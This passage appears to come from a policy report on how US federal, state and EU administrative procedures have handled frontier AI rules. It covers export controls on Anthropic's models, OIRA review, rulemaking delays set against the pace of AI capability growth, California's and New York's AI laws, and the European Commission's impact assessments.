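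The company negotiated instead. On 26 June the government let it offer Mythos to some "trusted" US organisations, reportedly about 100, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The department never explained the controls, but press reports suggested it acted after Amazon and other companies warned it that users could bypass the models' safeguards. In his letter lifting the ban on Fable, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget.

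Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No rule had established an approval process, its criteria or a time limit. Executive Order 14409 did not prevent such an approval, because its disclaimer means only that the order itself authorises no mandatory approval, and the department was using a different source of power.

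The order to Anthropic may also have affected whether other developers regard government requests as voluntary. CNA reported that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market overnight.

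The November chip rule makes individual orders easier to use for hardware. Its "is informed" provision lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to particular customers or countries. WilmerHale notes that BIS can notify companies one at a time.

### Do agencies avoid White House review?

Agencies may also try to avoid scrutiny by other parts of the executive branch. Jennifer Nou, a law professor at the University of Chicago, set out the main theory in *Agency Self-Insulation under Presidential Review* (2013). OIRA has limited staff and time, so an agency can protect a policy by making it harder or more time-consuming to review. It might issue guidance instead of a rule, hide a weak assumption in a long technical analysis, submit a draft just before a deadline, or first win the support of other agencies.

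An agency could, for example, split a rule with a yearly effect of $150 million into two rules of $75 million each, so that neither met the monetary threshold. In *Regulatory Bundling* (2019), Nou and Edward Stiglitz found evidence that agencies have instead put more subjects into each rule over time. Agencies may still split some rules, but they then have to do the work of rulemaking twice, and OIRA can usually recognise two halves of the same policy.

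It is harder to tell whether agencies lower their estimates to stay under $100 million. A cluster of rules just below the threshold would be good evidence, but agencies often publish no full estimate for such rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted costs with actual ones and found that agencies overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. This counts against a general habit of underestimating costs, although the sample was small and mostly covered environmental and workplace safety rules.

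The evidence that agencies use guidance to avoid rulemaking is also weaker than the theory suggests. Connor Raso found in *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010) that agencies issued few significant guidance documents compared with significant rules, and concluded that critics had exaggerated the problem. But his method could miss documents that an agency had failed to label as significant, which are the ones an evasive agency would produce.

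In *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (2014), Mendelson and Wiener give a reason why avoidance may be limited. Agencies deal with OIRA constantly, so an agency caught evading review can expect tougher treatment of its next rule. Mendelson and Wiener expect agencies to prefer tactics that are hard to detect. Nou and Stiglitz's 2016 study of missing agenda entries fits this account, since agencies did not appear to be hiding plans from the president.

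Agencies could avoid these procedures more easily in frontier AI than in most fields, because there are so few developers that an agency can negotiate with each one instead of writing a rule.

### Whether procedure works without courts

There is good evidence that agencies take a duty less seriously when nobody can sue over it. For its first 16 years, the Regulatory Flexibility Act barred courts from reviewing whether agencies complied. Small businesses complained that agencies were ignoring it, and Congress added judicial review in 1996. GAO studied the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, under which judicial review is much weaker, and subtitled its 1998 report *Reform Act Has Had Little Effect on Agencies' Rulemaking Actions*. In *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (2015), Raso found widespread avoidance and argued that when agencies did comply, the threat of a lawsuit was an important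 reason.

OIRA review is the main counterexample. No company can enforce it, yet agencies routinely submit their significant rules and wait for a decision. They do so because the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies and OIRA can stop a draft before anyone outside government sees it. For an ordinary rule, OIRA review is probably a stronger check than a lawsuit, which comes only after the agency has finished and may take years.

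But OIRA works for the president. It can stop an agency that departs from the president's policy, but it is poorly placed to resist a policy that comes from the president or a senior cabinet member. All three AI actions described above came from that level. President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, and Lutnick wrote the letter to Anthropic. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the chip rule. WilmerHale interprets that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

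Publicity has done somewhat better, though seldom through official procedures. Export licences for individual companies do not go out for public comment or appear in an agenda. On 19 November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China. The public got the figures, six months after the period they covered, because the committee had the power to obtain them and its chair wanted to publish them.

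## How much time do these procedures take, and does that matter for frontier AI?

A significant US rule takes about 500 days on average to go from proposal to final text, and OIRA's review is a fairly small part of that. AI models can improve a great deal in 500 days. How much the delay matters depends on what the rule requires, because some requirements go out of date much faster than others.

### From proposal to final rule

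The law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell used Unified Agenda data to measure how long agencies took to finish a rule after proposing it. In a letter to OMB, they gave these averages for proposals from 1995 to 2008:

| Type of rule | With a legal deadline | Without one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 487 days | 508 days | 503 days |
| Other | 311 days | 395 days | 385 days |

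Significant rules took about four months longer on average than others. The averages leave out proposals that agencies withdrew or had not yet finished, and the time agencies spent on a rule before proposing it.

Averages also varied widely between agencies, from 175 days at the Commerce Department to 517 at the EPA and 599 at the Labor Department. Commerce's figure is probably low because it issues so many routine fishing rules. Even at Commerce's average pace, the AI reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would not have become final until about March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the executive order that called for it.

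Estimates for economically significant rules differ more. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) found that these rules took 2.4 years on average, 41% longer than the average rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined 361 such rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days from a rule's first appearance in the agenda to its final publication.

One reason for the gap is that a few very slow rules raise an average but barely affect a median. In the Cato data, 40 rules took more than five years, while 167 took less than one year. The two groups also want different things. Public Citizen wants agencies to issue protections faster, while the Cato analysts think agencies face too few obstacles.

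The type of agency is a better guide to how long a frontier AI rule would take than either overall figure. The agency that runs Medicare, which issues many payment rules, took a median of just over a year. EPA's air office typically needed 2.5 years for a significant rule, and the four rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took a decade on average. A costly new safety requirement for AI developers would be more like the EPA and OSHA rules than the Medicare payment rules.

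### How long OIRA takes

OMB's director can add 30 days to OIRA's usual 90-day limit, and the agency head can ask for more time. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States found that reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011 and never averaged more than 62 days in any year. But it listed rules that, as of June 2013, had been at OIRA for more than a year. Crews says a typical review now takes about two and a half months.

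The length of an individual review is hard to predict. In 2007, the time between OIRA's receipt of an economically significant proposal and its publication averaged 71 days but ranged from 6 to 292.

The 503-day average includes only the second of OIRA's two reviews. Adding 71 days for the first review and the 60-day delay for major rules gives a rough total of 634 days. On those figures, a costly AI rule would take effect almost 21 months after an agency first sent it to OIRA.

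OIRA now aims to review repeals much faster. In October 2025 it set presumptive limits of 28 days for deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face, according to JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. OIRA could spend three months reviewing a new AI safety rule but might take only four weeks to review its repeal.

A slow rule may also be unfinished when a new president takes office. According to Ballotpedia, agencies withdrew 71 of the 100 rules whose reviews ended in January 2025, and 67 of the 132 whose reviews ended in January 2021.

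### Does procedure stop agencies from regulating?

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that federal rulemaking had "ossified". Since the 1970s, courts had demanded longer justifications for rules, while the White House and Congress had added reviews and analyses. On this theory, an agency that expects a lawsuit spends years preparing its defence, so it issues fewer rules, abandons some proposals and turns to guidance instead. McGarity noted that in the 1960s the Federal Trade Commission took one to two years to finish a rule after proposing it, whereas by 1992 an average rule might take five.

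Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the record of one department. They collected the rules that the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, had put through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990, 2,718 in all. They then compared the years before and after the supposed change in the mid-1970s:

| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
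|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

The department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half. It became slower, but it still finished about 90% of its rules within two years, and fewer than 1% took five years or more.

Yackee and Yackee suggest that the public gained something from the wait. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206. In a typical final rule from 1959, officials stated only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented". A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, came with almost 6,000 words summarising and answering the comments.

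Other research also found little ossification. Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long the rulemaking took.

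Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Interior study measured the wrong part of the process. Agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal, partly because courts may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. In a study Pierce cites, 90 EPA rules on air pollution took an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. At that ratio, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven years in total.

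He also argued that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, perhaps a hundred a year, and that most of Interior's rules were not among them. He conceded that nobody had studied the high-stakes rules systematically.

Pierce gives an example of what an agency can do without these constraints. In 1852, when steamboat boilers often exploded, Congress created a board of inspectors. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but courts could not review them. By his account, it took all the steps needed to reduce the explosions within five years. This is one case from a much smaller government, so we can't tell from it how much of the speed came from the lack of judicial review.

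Both of Pierce's main objections apply to frontier AI. A rule on the most capable models would be controversial, and an agency new to the subject would have a lot to learn before proposing one. The department's total output is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agency could write such a rule.

But these procedures don't set a fixed minimum time for rulemaking either. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation and the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and the Cato analysts counted 61 major final rules under the two laws by the end of 2012. His administration badly wanted those rules, and agencies completed them under the same procedures that supposedly cause ossification.

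### Do statutory deadlines help?

The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that, without a specific deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to act only "within a reasonable time". Congress can set a firm date instead. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. In their later letter, significant rules with deadlines took 21 days (4%) less than those without, and other rules took 84 days (21%) less. The comparison may understate the effect, because Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which are likely to take longer anyway.

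Sylvester (2024) reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 of these deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress set. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites an average delay of 386 days past the deadline, and 508 days for significant actions. Dodd-Frank required more than 400 rules, many within a year, but agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023.

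To meet a deadline, an agency has to move staff from other work, since the deadline doesn't give it more staff. Deadlines can also reduce public participation. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more likely to be interim final rules, which agencies issue before taking public comment. For AI, an agency with few technical experts might have to take them off model testing to write a rule on time.

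Wu proposes limiting court review of a rule as a reward for agencies that finish it by the deadline. This would give an overstretched agency a reason to hurry, but it would also remove a check on the rules most likely to contain mistakes. Wu acknowledges that agencies might make worse choices without that check.

The 180-day deadlines in the FRONTIER Act look ambitious because they allow little more than a third of the time that significant rules have taken to go from proposal to final text.

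### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear reactors, is a useful current comparison because it is a technical safety regulator whose rules came under OIRA review only in 2025. In May of that year, President Trump also ordered it to rewrite its regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, it had nine months to publish proposals and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue final rules.

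The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, tracks OIRA's reviews of NRC rules. The average review lasted 70 days as of September 2026, up from 66 in the June edition. Comment periods averaged 30 days. Two 70-day reviews would take about a quarter of the 18 months.

NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) lists one rule that the commission started in August 2025. The commission planned to publish the proposal on 30 April 2026 and the final version on the day of the deadline. That left under seven months for public comment, revision and the second review.

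In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target to meet the deadline in Executive Order 14300, with 21 proposed rules either published or due by July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). These plans don't show whether NRC finished every rule in time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) has a separate category for rules that NRC is still writing but no longer lists under the order, so a shorter list may have made the deadline easier to meet.

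The commission's experience suggests that a safety regulator can move quickly even with OIRA review. But the president had asked for these rules, and NRC already had experienced staff and a full set of regulations to revise. An agency writing the first binding rules for frontier AI might have none of these advantages.

### How far AI moves during a rulemaking

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate.

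Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect over the length of a rulemaking:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | About 300 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | About 3 times | About 11 times |

At the four-month rate, if models could handle one-hour tasks when an agency published its proposal, their successors would handle eight-hour tasks a year later. The length of tasks that models can handle would grow by about 50% during a single 70-day OIRA review.

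The recent pace is hard to confirm. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model had reached that level by May. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another two years.

Task length also doesn't measure risk, so a 64-fold increase in task length doesn't make a rule 64 times more urgent or out of date. A model that gives a short answer about making a weapon may be more dangerous than one that can work for days on ordinary software. Risk also depends on the developer's safeguards and on who can use the model.

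### Delay against haste

Delaying an effective rule can lead to preventable deaths. OSHA took more than 19 years to finish its rule on silica dust, which it expected to save more than 500 lives a year. By that estimate, finishing five years earlier would have saved about 2,500 more people. There is no comparable estimate for frontier AI, but the same reasoning applies. Until a rule takes effect, developers decide for themselves how much testing to do.

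*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, a study of economically significant rules, found that agencies finished sooner when they involved a wider range of staff, but the faster rules appeared more likely to lose in court. A rule that a court strikes down after a year may therefore protect the public less than a slower rule that survives.

A technical rule can also set the wrong requirement. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of 1990s US export controls on supercomputers that performed more than a certain number of operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Spending more time on the first rule would not have solved this problem,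 because any fixed number would have gone out of date. The government needed a better measure and a quick way to update it.

The case for speed is therefore strongest for requirements that go out of date slowly and do little harm if they are wrong, such as a duty to report test results. If the agency asks a poor question, companies waste some staff time and the agency can ask a better one next quarter. A rule that bars the release of any model with a particular test score is riskier, since a badly chosen test could block a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

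An agency that used the reports to design a release test would need to issue a second rule, with its own proposal, comment period and reviews. The models covered by that rule would probably be more capable than the ones in the first reports.

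## How have state procedures in the US handled AI rules?

The most informative state case is California, where the privacy agency did a full economic assessment of a package of rules on automated decision-making. The agency estimated in 2024 that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, and it narrowed the rules sharply before adopting them in 2025. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have led to much less rulemaking, mainly because legislators wrote most of the requirements into the statutes.

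### California's test for major regulations

A California agency must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment before it proposes a "major regulation", which SB 617 (California Legislature, 2011) defined as one with an economic impact of more than $50 million on businesses and individuals in the state. The requirement has applied since November 2013, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*.

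The $50 million threshold applies to any 12-month period between the date the agency expects to file the rule and one year after full implementation. An agency therefore can't avoid an assessment by phasing in the expensive parts later. The California Department of General Services' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* gives this wording and adds that agencies must not offset benefits against costs.

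The California Privacy Protection Agency's board paper, *Economic Assessment* (2024), goes further and describes economic impact as the sum of expected costs and benefits. Federal agencies can't add the two together, but on this reading a rule with $30 million in costs and $25 million in benefits would cross California's threshold.

The agency that writes the rule also makes the estimate. The definition in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11342.548* says "as estimated by the agency", and no office like OIRA decides which regulations are major. For a major regulation, the agency has to assess the effects on jobs, businesses, investment, competitiveness and innovation, as well as benefits such as better health and safety. It sends the assessment to the Department of Finance, which comments on the method but can't veto the rule. The agency then has to publish a summary of those comments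 and its response.

According to the regulations on Justia, an agency must submit the assessment at least 60 days before formally proposing a major regulation if it told the department about the plan on time, and at least 90 days before if it didn't.

Few rules reach this stage. The California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations SRIAs and Calendar* listed two assessments for 2026 as of July, one on tracking cannabis and one on the efficiency of replacement tires.

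### The rules on automated decision-making

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 through Proposition 24, and in 2022 it took over rulemaking under the state's privacy law from the attorney general. It then drafted rules that required cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The draft would also have given consumers new rights to opt out of some uses of automated decision-making technology, such as software that screens job or loan applications, and to find out how a business used it.

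Under the draft, businesses that used personal information to train certain AI systems would also have had to assess the risks and let consumers opt out. The rules could therefore have applied to developers of large generative models as well as the companies that used them.

Economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, examined the whole package of rules for the California Privacy Protection Agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). In a summary sent to the Department of Finance in August 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the package would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 each, and about $1 billion a year after that.

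The estimated benefits were much larger, starting at $1.5 billion in the first year and averaging $18.6 billion a year over ten years, as the California Department of Finance (2024) noted in its comments. Most of the first-year benefit came from reduced cybercrime, so the total was a poor guide to the value of the rules on automated decisions. A cybercrime estimate doesn't measure, for example, how much an applicant benefits from learning why software rejected them.

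The California Chamber of Commerce published a critique of the agency's figures by the consultancy CMC (2024). The chamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) summarised CMC's finding that the agency had understated the costs and overstated the savings. The chamber's members had an interest in this conclusion because they would have had to pay for compliance. But the benefit estimate did depend heavily on how much cybercrime the audits would prevent years later, which nobody could check.

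The agency's board voted 4–1 on 8 November 2024 to begin formal rulemaking. Alastair Mactaggart, who voted against, had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and thought the rules went too far. CalChamber (2025) also argued in its formal comments that the agency was exceeding its statutory authority and intruding on the role of the legislature and governor.

The board approved a narrower text on 1 May 2025 and adopted the final package on 24 July. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether agencies have followed the law, approved it in September. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a privacy think tank, still describes the new obligations as extensive.

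| | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Software that replaces human decisions or substantially helps people make them | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
| Uses covered by the rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions, extensive profiling (including for behavioural advertising) and some AI training | Significant decisions about credit, housing, education, employment and healthcare |
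| First cybersecurity audits | Within 24 months | Between 2028 and 2030, depending on revenue |
| Direct cost to businesses over ten years | More than $10 billion | About $4.8 billion |

The cost figures in the last row are staff estimates reported in Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*. Staff also told the board that the net benefits had risen substantially. But they had changed their model as well as the rules, so the increase doesn't show that narrowing the rules made them more valuable.

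The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

### Did the assessment or politics change the rules?

Political and legal pressure explains the timing of the change better than the assessment does. The agency had the $3.5 billion estimate by August 2024 and still voted in November to propose a broad package. Taken at face value, the assessment supported that decision, because average yearly benefits were more than 17 times average yearly costs.

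The board moved to narrow the rules after the public comment period. In February 2025 a group of state legislators objected that the agency was overreaching. On 4 April the board discussed narrowing the rules and gave staff directions for a new draft. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency on 23 April, urging it to limit the rules and warning of their cost to the technology industry. His letter probably made the narrower text harder to oppose, but the board had started work on it almost three weeks earlier.

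The assessment may still have influenced which parts the board cut. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported that staff had lowered their estimate of the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million. Those rules had substantial costs and few benefits measured in dollars, so the assessment made them look like the weakest part of the package. Industry and legislators also disliked them most, so it is hard to tell whether the assessment or the opposition led to the cuts.

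The assessment also gave opponents an official cost figure. CalChamber could cite the agency's own $3.5 billion estimate and argue that the real cost was higher. An agency that publishes a large cost and a speculative benefit can expect critics to quote the cost. An agency writing rules against rare AI disasters would have the same problem.

### What the frontier AI laws leave to agencies

The three state frontier AI laws leave much less for agencies to decide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely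 with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and reports.

The main difference for rulemaking is the power of the agencies, as Davis Polk notes:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that oversees incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) |
| Power to make rules | To accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports | The same, plus a general power to implement the Act |
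| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duty to recommend changes | Department of Technology, yearly from 1 January 2027 | The DFS office, yearly from 1 January 2028 |

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and advise the legislature on whether to change them. Its review must consider factors including thresholds in federal and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. The department can't change the definitions itself, so dangerous models trained with less compute than the definitions require would stay outside the law until the legislature amended it.

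New York's office has a similar limit. It can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act as needed, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but the legislature fixed the compute and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The office can recommend changes to the thresholds and the definition in its yearly report.

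The office has more freedom over procedure and paperwork. Under the amended act, published by the New York State Senate, each large developer must file a disclosure statement with all the information the office requires and renew it at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the programme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says DFS may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity, although federal efforts to limit state AI laws could hinder it.

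Under the RAISE Act, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least as strict as New York's. A developer can then follow the federal version, as long as it tells the office and sends it copies of its reports. If the federal version later becomes weaker than New York's, the office must revoke the designation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has similar requirements and adds independent audits of developers' safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The audits' value will depend on how detailed the standards for them are and who writes those standards. It is unclear which Illinois agency, if any, can set the standards by rule.

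### Would rules under these laws get an economic assessment?

A California rule that accepted a federal reporting standard would almost certainly cost far less than the $50 million threshold, so it would not need the full assessment. A $40 million audit requirement would also fall below the threshold on costs alone, although adding its benefits might push the total over. The privacy rules easily exceeded the threshold because they covered tens of thousands of businesses.

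New York's State Administrative Procedure Act requires a regulatory impact statement for most rules, whatever they cost. In it, the agency has to explain its legal authority, the need for the rule, the expected costs and paperwork, and the alternatives it considered. A low-cost reporting rule for a few AI developers would get this basic analysis in New York, even though it would fall below the monetary thresholds in California and Washington.

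### Regulatory agendas in New York and Illinois

New York law requires certain agencies, including the Department of Financial Services (DFS), to publish a regulatory agenda in the *State Register* each January. The statute (New York State Senate, *Regulatory agenda*) requires each agenda to list and briefly describe the subjects on which the agency is considering rules and to name an official who can answer questions. The agenda must also identify rules that may need an analysis of their effects on small businesses or rural areas. The agency must post the agenda on its website, where it can add entries during the year and must mark them as new for at least 30 days.

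Entries in New York's regulatory agenda contain less information than those in the federal Unified Agenda. New York doesn't require the agency to give an expected date, cite its legal authority or say how significant the rule will be. A developer could learn from an entry that the Department of Financial Services was considering rules on AI incident reports, but not when to expect them.

DFS can propose a rule that it did not list, but it must state in the notice of the proposed rule that the rule was not under consideration when it submitted its agenda. Others can check this public statement. If DFS had discussed the rule with developers before January, for example, a legislator could ask why it said the rule was not under consideration. DFS also has no duty to adopt the rules it did list.

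Illinois has a similar system under its Administrative Procedure Act. Agencies must submit agendas to the *Illinois Register* by 1 January and 1 July each year. Where practicable, the summary of each planned rule should include the rule's legal authority and expected proposal date. An agency can still adopt an unlisted rule. A joint legislative committee of 12 members can also block a rule by a three-fifths vote if it finds a serious threat to the public interest. Unlike OIRA, the committee doesn't work for the head of the executive branch.

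### Rules so far

No agency appears to have proposed a rule under the RAISE Act by December 2026. WBK's *State Regulatory Developments* reported that DFS published its 2026 agenda early in the year, but it is unclear whether the agenda mentioned AI. The governor signed the final version of the act only on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the January 2027 agenda will be the first that DFS prepares after its powers were settled. It is also unclear whether any Illinois agency has listed or proposed rules under SB 315.

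DFS has instead begun with an online portal and guidance. It opened the portal in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. In its guidance, DFS tells them to file summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The act already requires these summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, so the guidance sets the filing deadline. A developer could follow these instructions without seeing an agenda entry or a formal proposal.

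A formal rule would probably take much longer. New York passed a law on "buy now, pay later" loans in May 2025, and DFS asked for information that July. DFS released an early draft in February 2026 and formally proposed rules on 15 July, about 14 months after the law passed, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*. At the same pace, a proposal under the RAISE Act would appear in late May 2027. DFS had more reason to hurry with the loan rules, because the loan law can't take effect without them.

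DFS is also still hiring. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was the new office's first full-time employee. A new university centre at Binghamton will help the office review developers' frameworks.

### What a statute secures

A president can change the federal significance threshold in a day, as President Trump did in January 2025, but only the legislature can amend California's $50 million threshold. The yearly reviews in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also required by statute. A new governor could appoint officials who cared less about AI risk, but those officials would still have to produce the reports.

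One drawback of this stability is that the $50 million figure, which the legislature set in 2011, is not indexed to inflation, and neither is the federal threshold.

California courts can also enforce the duty to assess a rule's economic effects. In *Western States Petroleum Association v. Board of Equalization* (2013), the state Supreme Court invalidated a property tax rule for oil refineries because the tax board had not adequately assessed its economic impact. A business could challenge a California AI rule on the same ground, but Executive Order 12866 gives it no such claim against a federal agency that misjudges a rule's significance.

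But a statutory duty to publish an agenda is weak if nobody can enforce it, as the two missing editions of the Unified Agenda show. New York's agenda law sets no penalty for an agency that fails to publish, and its publication requirement expires on 31 December 2028. Unless the legislature extends the requirement, DFS could then stop publishing an agenda, two years after the RAISE Act takes effect.

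## How have the European Union's procedures handled AI rules?

The European Commission assessed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act in detail, but the assessment did not cover the Act's rules on frontier models, because legislators added those during negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act without a full assessment. EU procedures apply mainly when the Commission proposes a law, whereas American ones apply mainly to the rules that agencies write after a law has passed.

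### The Better Regulation system

In principle, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt them. The Commission prepares its proposals under internal guidelines called Better Regulation and a more detailed "toolbox".

The main requirement is an impact assessment, in which staff define a problem, compare ways of dealing with it and estimate their economic, social and environmental effects. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains in *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) that the Commission needs one when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a choice of policy options. Better Regulation has no equivalent of the $100 million threshold, so the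 Commission judges what is significant. A proposal that needs an impact assessment also needs a public consultation.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a Commission body that includes some outside members, reviews the draft assessment. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department normally revises the assessment and resubmits it. In November 2026, Tobacco Reporter's *EU Commission Watchdog Rejects Tobacco Impact Assessment* reported that the Board had issued a second negative opinion on planned tobacco laws. The Board reportedly doubted that the measures were proportionate and wanted more analysis of their tax effects. The proposals are now unlikely to appear before the end of 2026.

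The Board reviews the analysis behind a proposal but, unlike OIRA, does not check whether the proposal fits political priorities. The Commission's political leaders can also go ahead despite a second negative opinion.

Each autumn, the Commission publishes a work programme, the closest EU equivalent to the Unified Agenda. It lists the main proposals for the next year and the pending ones the Commission intends to withdraw. The 2027 edition lists a proposed regulation on late payments for withdrawal, according to EUbusiness' *Commission Work Programme 2027* (2026).

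The programme's dates can be accurate. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission promised in its 2025 programme to deliver a package of digital amendments in the last quarter of that year. The Commission published it on 19 November. But the Commission can propose laws it never listed. In 2024 it proposed loosening environmental rules for farmers after widespread protests, and later told the Ombudsman there had been "no planning of the initiative".

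The public can comment through the European Commission's Have Your Say website. The Commission uses it for "calls for evidence", which describe a planned initiative at an early stage, and for longer questionnaires that normally stay open for 12 weeks. In April 2026 the Commission announced in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) that it would try to consult the public only once on each initiative. It may also shorten the 12-week period by up to six weeks if it consults in other ways.

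### What binds the Commission

The EU's treaties require the Commission to consult widely. A 2016 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission says that the Commission "will carry out" impact assessments of initiatives expected to have significant effects, and that proposals in its work programme will have an assessment "as a general rule". The Better Regulation guidelines state that they are not legally binding.

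The Commission relied on that statement in its defence to the Ombudsman. She replied that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules, and under EU case law it needs good reasons to depart from them. But the Ombudsman can only recommend changes, so a company or campaign group that wants to overturn a law has to go to court.

A missing impact assessment does not automatically invalidate an EU law. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld a firearms law that the Commission had proposed without one, days after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The Court held that legislators could skip an assessment if the situation required doing so and they had enough other information to judge whether the law was proportionate. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court confirmed that Parliament and the Council may also depart from an assessment's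 conclusions.

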